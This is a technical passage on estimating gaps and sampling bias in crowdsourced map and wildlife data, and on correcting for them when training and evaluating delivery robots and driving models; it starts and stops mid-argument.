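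So far, the evidence that models benefit from memorizing places is good for recorded scenes but inconclusive for re-rendered ones. Training DrivoR several times with and without data from Pittsburgh, and scoring the two kinds of scenes separately, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

Remembering places is not a fault if a company's robots only use streets that it has recorded. A test on those streets is then the relevant one, provided that the training and test recordings come from different days. The test score becomes misleading when the company sends robots into a district that it has never recorded.

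### Places outside the whole dataset

A geographic split can only use places that somebody has recorded. NAVSIM's test districts are new to the model, but a company chose to drive in them, as it did in the training districts. Mapillary's contributors had also heavily photographed the two test cities used by Ho and colleagues.

Newer datasets have the same limit. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel et al., 2026) presents recordings from three German cities, Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. The team made the dataset partly because existing ones with detailed maps concentrate on North America and Asia. They are withholding the maps of a fourth city, Stuttgart, for future tests. Stuttgart will be a fair test of performance in a new city, but not in a town that mappers have neglected, because the team mapped it to the same high standard as the others.

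Suppose a city has 100 districts and contributors have recorded 60 of them. A developer trains a model on 45 of those, tests it on the other 15 and finds an error rate of 10%. If the 40 unrecorded districts resemble the test districts, the model should do about as well there. If they have unpaved lanes and no kerbs, the error rate there might be 50%. The average over the 55 districts the model wasn't trained on would then be 39%, but the test result would still be 10%.

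With crowdsourced labels, even the 10% may be too low. A geographic split separates the training and test districts, but the labels for both still come from the same volunteers' map and have the same kinds of omission.

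## Detecting gaps in the data and during operation

An empty stretch of map can mean that nothing is there or that nobody looked. To tell which, an analyst needs other evidence, such as a second map, the edit history or a visit to the street. Trained models pose a similar problem, since a confident prediction of "no crossing" can come from a clear view of a road without one or from training labels that left crossings out.

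### Comparing the map with another source

The most direct check is to compare OSM with a reference map, such as a city's own record of its crossings. The analyst matches features that lie close together in the two maps and calculates the share of the reference features that OSM contains. This share is a good estimate of OSM's completeness if the reference map is complete, or if its gaps are unrelated to OSM's.

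Reference maps often have gaps of their own. *How Good Is Open Bicycle Network Data* (Viero, 2024) compared OSM's cycling infrastructure across Denmark with the official GeoDanmark data and found that neither was good enough alone for analysing the cycling network. The study also rejected the common shortcut of treating a low density of cycle tracks as a sign of missing data. A rural district with few tracks on the map may be badly mapped or may just have few tracks.

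Comparing totals is easier than pairing features, but errors can cancel out. If OSM and the city each list 20 crossings in a district, they may not be the same 20. Pairing solves this but can produce false matches, as the OpenStreetMap Wiki warns. For example, if OSM has a crossing on the north side of a junction and the city has one on the south side, a loose matching rule will pair them and miss both gaps.

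Where no official map exists, software can generate one to compare with OSM. In *Measuring Completeness of Road Network in OpenStreetMap*, the mapping company Kontur describes taking a global set of roads that Facebook had detected with AI and removing every road that matched one in OSM. The remaining roads are possible gaps in OSM. This method can't detect roads that both the volunteers and the software missed.

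OSM contributors have also tried recording that they have checked an area. In a completeness statement, a contributor declares that the map contains every feature of some kind in an area, so a blank there means the feature is absent. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, shows how software could use these statements to work out whether a search result is complete. The computation should be easy for the simple statements in OSM. It is harder to agree on what a statement means and to keep it up to date. A contributor who declares a district's crossings complete may have ignored the unmarked ones, and the city can paint a new crossing the next day.

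### Saturation curves

An analyst can estimate a map's completeness from its own history when there is no second source to compare it with. Volunteers typically add few features at first, then many, then fewer again as they run out of things to map. *Investigating the completeness and omission roads of OpenStreetMap data in Hubei, China* (2019) cites earlier research that calls these stages start, growth and saturation. The analyst plots the number of mapped features against time, fits a curve that levels off, and treats the final level as the real total. The estimated completeness is the current count divided by that total.

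One such curve is

mapped features = A × t ÷ (h + t)

where t is the time in years, A is the final level and h is the time it takes to reach half of A. Take an invented district with 50 crossings on the map after two years, 67 after four and 80 after eight. This curve fits those counts with A = 100 and h = 2, so the map is 80% complete. But an exponential curve that starts from 18 crossings passes through the same three points and levels off at 85, which would make the map 94% complete. The counts alone can't settle which curve is right.

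In *Assessing shop completeness in OpenStreetMap for two federal states in Germany*, Brückner, Schott and colleagues (2021) estimated completeness by fitting several types of curve to the number of shops mapped over time in 57 districts. S-shaped curves tended to give lower estimated totals, and therefore higher completeness, than curves without a slow start. Completeness estimates ranged from 42% to almost 100%. No curve was suitable for 13 districts, in five cases because the number of shops was still rising steadily. Ten of the 13 looked far from saturation, so leaving them out probably made the average completeness estimate too high.

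A curve also levels off if mappers lose interest. If a district's three most active contributors map 80 of its 200 crossings and then move away, the count stays at 80 and the map appears nearly complete under this method. Brückner and colleagues guarded against this by checking that every district still had enough active contributors. That check would be weaker for crossings, because contributors can be busy adding shops without mapping any crossings. The count can also level off because volunteers have mapped every crossing visible in aerial images but none of those hidden under trees.

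Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017), in *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, fitted S-shaped curves to the length of road in each country. To check the results separately, they compared OSM with satellite images around 45 sample points in each country, with extra weight on populated areas. The 8,370 views contained an average of about 72 street segments that were in OSM and 10 that were missing. They concluded that OSM contained about 83% of the world's roads in January 2016. In a 2017 update, described in the paper's *Supporting information*, both methods gave 89%.

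This agreement is good evidence that saturation curves work for roads over large areas, where losing a few contributors hardly matters. It is weaker evidence for a single district, and it does not extend to sidewalks, which the visual check did not cover.

### Two incomplete sources

Comparing two incomplete sources can give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this idea to count animals. They mark and release some, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

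For crossings, suppose that volunteers have mapped 60 in a district, an image detector finds 50, and 40 are in both sets. The map contains 40 of the detector's 50, or 80%. If the detector's finds are a fair sample of all the crossings, the map should contain about 80% of the total as well. The total is therefore about

60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The two sources together list 70 different crossings, so about five are in neither.

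With these counts, chance alone gives a standard error of about three crossings. The error is much larger if both sources miss the same places. For example, if there are 25 more crossings under dense trees, where neither the detector nor volunteers working from aerial images can see them, the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 75 crossings and 80% completeness. But the real total is 100, so the map is only 60% complete.

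Other faults make the map look less complete than it is. If volunteers map the shaded streets on foot while the detector covers the open ones, the overlap is small and the estimated total is too high. False detections have a similar effect. If five of the detector's 50 detections are actually parking bays, the map contains 40 of the 45 real crossings the detector found, which is 89% rather than 80%.

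According to the encyclopedia article *Mark and recapture*, two samples are not enough to test the method's key assumption directly. A third source, such as a survey on foot, can show whether the first two tend to miss the same crossings. A detector trained on OSM labels will tend to miss the kinds of crossing that OSM lacks, and the estimate will then be too optimistic. There seem to be no published uses of this method for crossings in OSM, so its accuracy there is unknown.

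### Counting the species that nobody has seen

Wildlife surveys have the advantage of repeated visits. A species accumulation curve plots the number of species found against the number of visits or places, and it flattens as surveys find fewer new species. Hugo and Altwegg used these curves to estimate how complete the bird atlas was in each environmental zone. They added the visited grid cells in 1,000 random orders, averaged the results, and fitted a curve. They used the level at which this curve flattened as their estimate of the number of species in the zone.

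Accumulation curves plot effort on the horizontal axis, whereas OSM's saturation curves plot time. If birdwatchers lose interest in a zone, its accumulation curve stops early but does not flatten, so the zone does not look fully surveyed in the way an OSM area can look fully mapped when mapping drops off. The accumulation curve can still flatten too soon if all the visits are to the same kind of habitat.

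The Chao estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, replaces the curve with a short calculation:

estimated species = observed species + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of species that observers recorded exactly once, and f₂ is the number recorded exactly twice. Many single records suggest that observers have missed other species. If birdwatchers have recorded 80 species, 12 of them once and six twice, they have probably missed about 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12. The estimated total is then 92, and the list is about 87% complete. If they had recorded only two species once and still six twice, the estimated total would barely exceed 80.

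This estimate is best read as a minimum, because some species may be so hard to find that the single records barely reflect them. It also can't account for birds in habitats that nobody visited. Misidentifications inflate the estimate, since a wrong name often appears only once.

OSM normally has one record for each crossing, however many people have walked over it, so f₁ and f₂ have no useful meaning there. Repeated street photographs suit the method better. If a detector finds 50 crossings in photographs from several drives, with ten appearing in only one drive (f₁) and ten in exactly two (f₂), the estimated total is 50 + 100 ÷ 20 = 55. This estimate covers only the streets the drivers used.

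### Where a trained model still applies

A developer also needs to know whether the training data include anything like the new district. Ecologists face the same question when they train a model on a few hundred field sites and use it to map a continent. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed calculating a model's area of applicability, the area where its cross-validation error should hold on average.

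They compare places by their predictors, the variables that the model uses, such as rainfall and temperature. They rescale each predictor so that its standard deviation is one, then multiply it by its importance in the model. A large difference in an unimportant variable therefore counts for little. For each new place, they calculate a dissimilarity index:

DI = distance to the nearest training point ÷ average distance between training points

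Both distances are measured in the weighted predictor space. In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. An index of zero means that the training data contain a place with identical predictors. An index above one means that the new place is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

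To set a threshold, they also calculate the index for each training point, using the nearest training point from a different cross-validation fold (one of the parts the data is divided into). These values show how unfamiliar the test cases were when the developer measured the model's error. In the 2020 version, a place is outside the area of applicability if its index exceeds 95% of these values. The current default threshold is the highest value after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025, *Estimation of local training data point densities*). *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) used this newer rule on a 100-metre grid of the Carpathians to find where a forest model might work beyond its study area.

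Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated tasks with known true values across Europe. In one example, they trained a random forest on 50 sites to predict a value between 0 and 1. Its cross-validation error was 0.08, close to the true error of 0.07 inside the area of applicability but far below the true error of 0.38 outside it.

### Distance on the ground and distance in features

Geographic distance is a poor substitute for the dissimilarity index. A suburb 500 kilometres away may have the same wide streets and painted crossings as the training data, while a steep lane two streets from the depot may resemble nothing in that data. The lane is probably the harder case for a model that receives camera images rather than coordinates.

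The two distances tend to rise together because nearby places resemble each other. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for assessing spatial models, gives this as a reason predictions often get worse farther from the training sites. A developer can therefore use distance on the ground as a first guess, but it won't identify the lane.

Camera images do not come with a short list of predictors such as rainfall, but Meyer and Pebesma mention an earlier proposal to measure distances between the internal features that a neural network calculates. Developers could do this with street photographs, although Meyer and Pebesma tested their own threshold only on random forests.

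### Criticism of the area of applicability

One photograph of an unpaved lane could put every similar lane inside the area of applicability, although a model can learn little from one example. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count how many training points lie within the threshold distance of each new place. In a simulation with randomly placed training sites, this count explained 74% of the variation in the model's average error, while the dissimilarity index explained 57%. With clustered sites, the count explained 71% and the index 40%. In their map of plant diversity in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites.

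The area also depends on how the developer tests the model. Meyer and Pebesma repeated their example with 500 training points in 50 clusters:

| Cross-validation | Estimated error | True error inside the area | Size of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 | smaller |
| Leaving out whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 | considerably larger |

Each error estimate was about right for its own area. Quoting the error of 0.021 for the larger area would be a mistake.

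Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge other weaknesses. Taking the logarithm of a predictor leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area of applicability. They also have no formal statistical argument for the weights. Their simulated values followed closely from the predictors, so unfamiliar conditions caused most of the errors. The index would predict errors less well with noisier data. A high index shows that the training data give little reason to trust a prediction, but the prediction may still be right.

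The check is still necessary with geographic splits. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) found that even spatial cross-validation was too optimistic when a model had to extrapolate, and that its estimates were closer to the true accuracy inside the area of applicability. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) reached a similar result using adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell the sampled places from the places where the model will make predictions. The more accurate the classifier is, the more the two sets differ. When this dissimilarity exceeded 90%, all three kinds of cross-validation in the study underestimated the error.

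A robotics firm could train such a classifier to distinguish its existing training photographs from new ones taken in the district it wants to enter. If the classifier can barely tell them apart, the new streets look similar to those in the training photographs. Easy separation may mean that the streets differ, or only that the firm changed its camera.

### Warnings while the robot is moving

Advance checks cannot cover every street, so operators also want warnings during a trip. An out-of-distribution score measures how much a camera image differs from the training images. One simple version treats low confidence in the model's top answer as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. Another, much like the dissimilarity index, measures the image's distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal feature space.

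The operator has to choose a threshold for the score, which is difficult when unfamiliar scenes are rare. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the score flags 90% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones, there will be 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Only about a quarter of the warnings would be right.

A detection rate also depends on which unfamiliar scenes researchers used to measure it. They can add fog, darkness or a dirty lens to scenes from the same streets as the training set. The delivery drone that trained by day and flies at night, for example, faces new lighting but not a new place. A score that reliably detects darkness may miss an unfamiliar type of kerb, so an operator entering a new district needs a detection rate measured in places outside the training data.

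Ensemble disagreement can also warn of gaps in the data. Developers train several versions of a model and treat a scene as doubtful if the versions make different predictions. But the versions can agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same data. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulation, the spread among the random forest's 500 trees did not match the pattern of true errors, while the dissimilarity index correlated with those errors at 0.71. The simulation used an environmental model, so it is only indirect evidence about robots.

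Two recent methods calculate uncertainty and have results from places outside their training data, but they use it to improve accuracy and not to warn anyone. Zou and colleagues, who match street photographs to OSM, first search the map coarsely and then calculate

U = 1 − weight of the best match ÷ total weight of the matches around it

The weight is an exponential function of the matching score. If the best match has 90% of the total weight, U is 0.1 and the software refines the position within a small area. If U is higher, the software searches a larger area.

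On Mapillary photographs, about a third of the final positions were still more than five metres off. U would be a useful alarm if it were higher in those cases, but the paper does not report whether it was. It may not have been, because U compares the best match only with others nearby, so a wrong position can have a low U if it matches much better than the positions around it. This could happen when OSM lacks the building in front of the camera and a similar corner exists elsewhere on the map.

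Liu and colleagues worked with company-collected driving data. For each point on a predicted lane line or crossing, their model gives coordinates and a value σ for the likely error. During training, each coordinate adds a penalty of

log(2σ) + |error| ÷ σ

A small σ lowers the first term but increases the penalty for any error. The total penalty is lowest when σ equals the typical error, so the model learns to give a larger σ where its predictions tend to be worse. The method gives more weight to image features with a small σ. The complete system scored 5.7 points higher than earlier methods on new streets in nuScenes and 4.3 points higher on the split by city.

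Those gains measure the accuracy of the predicted map, not how often a large σ coincided with a wrong line. The model also gives σ only for points it predicts, so σ cannot flag a crossing that the model misses altogether.

### Conflict between map and camera

Comparing the robot's map with its camera images is the most direct way to find a mapping gap during a trip:

| | Camera software detects a crossing | Camera software detects none |
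|---|---|---|
| **Crossing on the map** | probably a real crossing | removed, hidden from view or missed by the software |
| **No crossing on the map** | gap in the map, or a false detection | no crossing, or both have missed it |

An operator can review the two cells where map and camera disagree. One sighting is rarely enough to change the map, since parking bays can look like crossing stripes, but repeated sightings from different trips are much stronger evidence. The bottom right cell triggers no review, even though it can contain the most serious gaps. For example, volunteers and software can both miss a crossing when its paint is worn.

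Conflicting position estimates can also reveal errors in a map. The vehicle with the deliberately damaged lidar map detected the damage because map matching gave a very different position from its other sensors. That experiment had only two damaged areas, too few to estimate a general detection rate, and it did not test whether the vehicle could recognise unfamiliar streets.

### When the model has learned the gap

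A model trained on data with missing labels can pass all of these checks. If volunteers have mapped only one sidewalk in five, the model predicts "no sidewalk" with about 80% confidence even for a photograph that clearly shows one.

The photograph resembles thousands in the training set, so its out-of-distribution score and dissimilarity index are low. Five versions of the model learn the same omission, so their outputs match. The robot's position is correct. Neither the map nor the model's output shows a sidewalk, so they do not conflict.

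Detecting the error requires an observation independent of the volunteers' map. A person can check the street on foot, or a developer can run a detector trained on professional labels. Lidar may also help, since it can measure a raised kerb whether or not the map shows one.

Even a small survey can test how completely OSM covers a district's crossings. If a tenth of them were missing, the chance that 30 randomly chosen crossings were all on the map would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding all 30 on the map is therefore fairly strong evidence that it has at least 90% of the district's crossings. Crossings on the same street tend to be mapped or missing together, so the 30 should come from many streets. The surveyor should pick those streets at random, because a walk along the main roads would repeat the access skew that may have caused the gaps, and should search them before looking at the map.

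### Checks before entering a new district

The order below combines these methods but is not an established procedure. It starts with the checks that take the least effort, so that an operator can rule out an obviously unsuitable map before sending anyone to the district.

1. List the features that the robots depend on, such as crossings, kerb ramps and steps, and check each type separately.
2. Examine the map's history. A count that is still rising quickly means that mapping is unfinished. A flat count is encouraging only if people are still actively mapping that type of feature.
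3. Compare the map with official data, or with a detector that did not learn from OSM. Calculate the overlap separately for main roads, back streets and streets under trees. If both sources probably miss the same places, treat the estimated completeness as an upper limit.
4. Take photographs in the district with the robot's own camera, under human control. Measure how far they are from the training images and count how many similar training images there are.
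5. Survey randomly chosen streets on foot, and compare the results with both the map and the model's predictions. Do this even if the earlier checks found nothing wrong, because a model with missing labels could have passed them.
6. Begin service with a person supervising every road crossing. Log the places where map and camera disagree, and send someone to inspect a random sample of the places where both show nothing.

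## Correcting for sampling effort and collecting missing data

A developer who finds that a district has few records can reweight the existing data or collect more. Ecologists have worked hard on reweighting, partly because they depend on old museum records that nobody can collect again. *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches* points out that a larger data set doesn't solve the problem if people gather it in the same uneven way. The analyst needs some measure of the sampling effort behind the records.

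### Related species as a measure of effort

In places with conditions x, sightings of a species follow its abundance λ(x) times the effort b(x), as explained earlier. Records of related species can serve as a measure of that effort, as they did in the Swedish ignorance scores. If the total number of birds were the same everywhere, dividing woodpecker records by all bird records would cancel the effort:

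woodpecker records ÷ all bird records ∝ λ(x)b(x) ÷ b(x) = λ(x)

A wood near a town might have 30 woodpecker records among 600 bird records, while a remote wood has five among 50. By raw count, woodpeckers appear six times as common near the town. But they make up 5% of the bird records there and 10% in the remote wood, so by share they appear twice as common in the remote wood.

Most models do this indirectly. They compare the places where people saw a species with "background" places, usually picked at random, that represent the region. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) proposed using as background every place with a record of any species in the same group, such as all birds. With this target-group background, the sightings and the background have the same skew, so a model can't separate them by learning where people go.

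The method needs two assumptions. People must record all species in the group in the same way, and once the model accounts for local conditions, their choice of place must be unrelated to the presence of the species. A weed that grows on disturbed ground beside roads violates the second assumption unless the model includes disturbance. Even when both hold, the model only ranks places. Its output is

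1 ÷ (1 + r ÷ P)

where P is the true chance that the species is present and r is an unknown constant. The output rises with P, so the order is right, but an output of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance.

Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, raised the more serious objection that the method replaces a bias from effort with a bias from species richness, because the number of other species varies from place to place. In their example, a species lives in 20% of the squares in each of two habitats, but the second habitat has twice as many records of all species together. The target species' share of the records falls from 50% in the first habitat to 25% in the second, so it wrongly appears half as common there.

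An analyst could apply the same method to OSM by dividing a district's mapped crossings by all its mapped street features. A shopping district with hundreds of benches, bins and bicycle stands would appear to have few crossings. Some mappers may also add benches but ignore crossings, which would break the assumption that people record the whole group in the same way.

### Tests with separate surveys

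Phillips and colleagues tried the method on 226 species from six regions. They trained the models on opportunistic records, with a median of 57 per species, and tested them on planned surveys that also recorded where species were absent. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and measures the chance that a model ranks a random site with the species above a random site without it.

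| Model | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Generalized additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |

These gains are modest, but the choice of background mattered about as much as the choice of model. The correction helped most where the records were most skewed. In Ontario, where people had recorded mainly in the populous south, it raised Maxent's score for the golden-crowned kinglet from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.84. The uncorrected model had learned where the birdwatchers were. In South America, the correction slightly lowered the scores of two of the four models, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

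The team would have rejected the method if they had relied on a poor test, which measured how well Maxent separated survey sites with a species from random places instead of from surveyed sites without it. On that test, the corrected models scored 0.717 and the uncorrected ones 0.820. Syfert, Smith and Coomes (2013), in *The Effects of Sampling Bias and Model Complexity on the Predictive Performance*, similarly found that correction greatly improved predictions of independent survey data but seemed to make them worse on a withheld quarter of the training records. The withheld records had the same geographic skew as the rest, so a model could score well by predicting where people record. A robotics firm could make the same mistake if it balances its training data and then tests on a random part of the original collection.

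The evidence for a more recent variant is weaker for this reason. Milanesi, Mori and Menchetti (2020), in *Observer‐oriented approach improves species distribution models from citizen science data*, modelled 15 Italian mammals from 6,701 iNaturalist sightings. For each mammal, they treated the places where its observers had recorded any other species, including plants, as places without the mammal. They also gave the model the number of observations, observers and recording days in each square as measures of effort.

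The AUC rose for every species, by as little as 0.009 for the chamois and as much as 0.128 for the red fox. However, the team tested the models on a random tenth of the same data, because they had no planned surveys of these mammals. The two versions also used different sets of presumed absences, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The team changed the absences and added the effort measures at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. The researchers reported that the corrected maps looked closer to expert knowledge of where the mammals live.

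Their method also assumes that people who report a species once will report it whenever they see it. This is doubtful for foxes, since someone who reports their first sighting may not bother to report their tenth.

### Effort proxies

Sometimes there is no suitable group of related records. O'Neill, Häkkinen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the potential of social media and citizen science data*, mapped a British damselfly partly from posts on Facebook, Twitter and Flickr. Finding comparable posts about other insects would have taken far too long, so they used effort proxies, variables that predict where people record, such as distance to a road or city.

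Fithian and colleagues write this kind of model as

log(λ(s)b(s)) = α + βx(s) + γ + δz(s)

Here x(s) describes the habitat at place s, and z(s) contains the effort proxies. The analyst fits the whole equation to the sightings, then predicts the species everywhere with z set to one fixed value. O'Neill and colleagues used the median of each proxy. Warton and colleagues set the distances to the nearest main road and urban area to zero, which gives the sightings expected if every place had ideal access. The prediction is still relative, because sightings alone can't separate α from γ.

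Warton and colleagues tested this on 62 species of trees and shrubs in and around the Blue Mountains near Sydney, again using planned surveys. The correction improved predictions for 52 species and worsened them for ten, and the average gain was small. It also predicted better than target-group background for 40 species, but target-group background did much better for four, and the average difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

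Effort proxies work badly when they are closely correlated with habitat. The main roads in the Blue Mountains tend to follow ridges, so a plant with many roadside records may be more common on ridges or just easier to find there. In south-eastern Australia, Fithian and colleagues found that estimated effort almost coincided with the daily temperature range, because most people live near the coast. When the same variable affects both the species and the recorders, the two effects can't be separated, as with the koalas near roads. The method also assumes that effort doesn't change how the species responds to its habitat. It needs enough sightings to estimate effort, and rare species may not have them.

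Analysts can combine the two approaches. *Transnational conservation to anticipate future plant shifts in Europe* used the density of about 6.7 million plant records as an effort proxy, alongside distances to roads and cities. No correction method is standard yet. *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* (Fourcade, Engler and colleagues, 2014) compared five methods because researchers had not agreed on a guideline.

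### Sightings compared with animal tracks

In Norway, Cretois, Simmonds and colleagues (2021) measured the effort more directly. In *Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data*, they compared volunteers' sightings of moose, roe deer and wild reindeer with positions from about 500 animals wearing tracking devices. Volunteers saw reindeer an average of 3.6 kilometres from the nearest road, while the tracked reindeer averaged 8.3 kilometres. Moose sightings were hardly closer to roads than the tracked moose were, but they were much closer to settlements, at 3.7 kilometres compared with 6.8 for the tracked moose.

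For each species, the team trained a model to distinguish sightings from tracked positions using roads, settlements, forest cover and the number of people on nearby paths (and, for moose and roe deer, the local population). The result estimates where a volunteer is likely to see an animal. They then drew background points mostly from such places and used them with the sightings to map suitable habitat. Finally, they compared this map with one made from the tracks:

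| Species | Sightings | Correlation without correction | Correlation with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | 160 | −0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wild reindeer | 183 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Roe deer | 316 | 0.65 | about the same |

Without the correction, the moose map tended to mark good habitat as poor, and the reindeer model wrongly suggested that reindeer prefer to be near roads. Like the tracks, the corrected model showed that reindeer avoid roads.

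The correction did not bring the estimated effects of altitude and farmland any closer to those from the tracks, and in some cases it moved them further away. Cretois and colleagues suggest that they may have misunderstood how these features influence where volunteers go. They also used the tracking data both to estimate the effort and to judge the result, which probably makes the method look better than it is. An independent test would compare the corrected map with tracks from animals whose data were not used to estimate the effort.

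A robot fleet's own logs contain something like these tracks, showing where the robots go regardless of where volunteers like to take pictures. A developer could compare the logs with Mapillary's photographs to find which kinds of street volunteers avoid. The logs would not help with streets the robots have not yet visited.

### Repeated visits

People also miss things in the places they do visit. Occupancy models separate the probability ψ that a species lives at a site from the probability p that one visit detects it there. If observers visit every site twice, the expected shares of sites are:

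- detected on both visits: ψp²
- detected on one visit: 2ψp(1 − p)
- never detected: 1 − ψ + ψ(1 − p)²

If observers visit 1,000 sites twice and detect a species on both visits at 150 sites, on one visit at 300 and on neither at 550, counting the sites with a sighting gives an occupancy of 45%. But twice as many sites have one detection as two, so 2(1 − p) ÷ p = 2 and the detection probability p is 50%. Occupancy ψ is therefore 0.15 ÷ 0.5² = 60%, so the species probably lives at about 150 of the 550 sites where no one detected it.

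This assumes that the species doesn't come or go between visits, that nobody misidentifies it, and that a miss on one visit doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. The simple version also assumes the same p at every site. The estimate will be too low if observers can hardly ever detect the species at some sites.

Street photographs from several drives could serve as repeated visits. A parked van may hide a crossing on Monday and be gone on Thursday, so the model can estimate how many crossings a detector misses because of vans. Crossings that trees hide on every drive would still be uncounted, as they are when an analyst compares two incomplete maps.

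Occupancy models also don't correct for the choice of sites. If birdwatchers visit only attractive woods, an occupancy estimate of 60% applies only to attractive woods. *Accounting for imperfect detection and survey bias in statistical analysis* (Dorazio, 2014) presents a model that accounts for both missed individuals and the biased choice of survey locations.

### Combining sightings with planned surveys

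Planned surveys give the analyst something to check the sightings against. Fithian and colleagues had more than 32,000 survey sites for their 36 species of eucalypt, but four of the species occurred at fewer than 20 of them. They therefore fitted one model to surveys and sightings together. For species k:

log λₖ(s) = αₖ + βₖx(s)

log bₖ(s) = γₖ + δz(s)

The sightings depend on the product λₖ × bₖ, while the surveys depend on λₖ alone. A few surveys can therefore answer questions that the sightings can't, such as whether a tree is common near the coast or only often seen there. δ has no subscript k because the model assumes that effort follows the same geographic pattern for every species. If volunteers spend five times as much time near Sydney as in a similar region, they should over-record every species there by about the same factor. This lets well-surveyed species help correct the records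 of a species that the surveys missed entirely.

The combined model predicted withheld data substantially better for species with few survey records. Its main assumption would fail if, for example, most people who record one species live in Sydney and most who record another live in Newcastle.

In street maps, a survey of one feature might be used to correct the counts of another. For example, a survey might find that OpenStreetMap (OSM) contains 80% of the crossings in the north of a city and 20% of those in the south. OSM also has 40 kerb ramps in the north and 20 in the south, but nobody has surveyed the ramps. If mappers neglect ramps in the same pattern as crossings, the true numbers are in the ratio 40 ÷ 0.8 to 20 ÷ 0.2, or 50 to 100. The south would then have twice as many ramps as the north, although OSM shows half as many. But if a group of wheelchair users has carefully mapped the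 ramps in the south, this correction makes the estimate worse. Even a correct total doesn't give a robot the locations of the missing ramps.

*Data fusion and integrated species distribution models for three endangered ferns* is a recent example of a combined model and uses distance to access roads as its only proxy for sampling effort. It cites the view that there is no "fully statistically defensible" way to correct data collected without a sampling design. That standard is probably too strict for practical work, but the concern is a good reason to want at least a small survey with a sampling design.

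### Weighting an agent's training data

A fully labelled photograph shows where crossings are absent as well as where they are present, so it is more like a survey visit than a wildlife sighting. Recording absences makes uneven sampling effort less harmful. Phillips and colleagues simulated a species in Ontario, with 50 times more sampling effort in the south than in the north. A model trained on presences and absences still produced a roughly correct map, while one trained on presences and random background points produced a map only weakly related to the truth.

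The most direct correction for labelled data is importance weighting. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

where p(x) is how often the robot meets that kind of scene and q(x) is how often it occurs in the training data. Under the effort formula given earlier, this means that a scene half as likely to be recorded gets twice the weight. Take 900 urban and 100 rural photographs for a robot that will divide its time evenly between city and country:

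- urban weight = 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56
- rural weight = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

The two groups now count equally, but the average depends heavily on 100 photographs. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

If individual results vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is about as uncertain as an average over 360 evenly collected photographs. With 990 urban and ten rural photographs, that number would fall to about 40.

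Weighting is most clearly useful for test results, because it requires no retraining. In the earlier example of a model that does worse in rural areas, weighting would correct the measured error from 7.5% to 17.5%. With 900 urban and 100 rural test scenes, the weighted figure has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a test set of 500 urban and 500 rural scenes.

Real scenes do not divide neatly into two types, so the developer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier, as in adversarial validation, to distinguish the training photographs from unlabelled ones taken in the robot's working area. If there are equal numbers of each, a training photograph that the classifier rates as 80% likely to come from the working area gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. As before, a change of camera can mislead the classifier.

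Chen and Gomes built this idea into a neural network for eBird in *Bias Reduction via End-to-End Shift Learning* (2019). Their Shift Compensation Network estimates how the birdwatchers' data differ from the places scientists want to know about, and reweights the training examples while it learns to predict birds. It predicted birds better than standard models that ignored the difference. The experiment didn't involve robots, and neural networks have changed a great deal since then.

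### Do weights help large neural networks?

Weights lose much of their effect once a large network fits its training photographs almost perfectly, because training adjusts the network in proportion to its remaining errors. A rural photograph with a loss of 0.001 then contributes only 0.005 to the total loss, even with a weight of 5. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced networks early in training but that the effect faded later. Some techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely restored part of the effect. These results are consistent with the theory discussed earlier, in which weighting helps mainly when a model can't fit all kinds of scene at once.

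Changing the mix of training data can still affect how well robots perform. In *Re-Mix* (2024), Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues adjusted how much each of several data sets contributed to training robots that handle objects. The robots performed better with the adjusted mix than with equal shares or shares chosen by people. But the researchers set the shares by the model's learning progress, not by an estimate of how much recording people had done in each place. The Zurich team similarly limited each city's share and plain stretches of street, but did not measure what effect those limits had.

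No published study seems to have estimated contributors' sampling effort and used it to correct an embodied agent. The case for doing so is based on work in ecology and general machine learning.

There is also a way for weights to do harm. Suppose that volunteers have mapped 90% of the sidewalks in one district and 20% in another, that the districts look alike, and that nine tenths of the photographs come from the well-mapped one. For a clearly visible sidewalk, a model trained on these map labels learns a probability of

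0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

and correctly predicts a sidewalk. Now the developer reweights the data for a fleet that will spend 70% of its time in the poorly mapped district:

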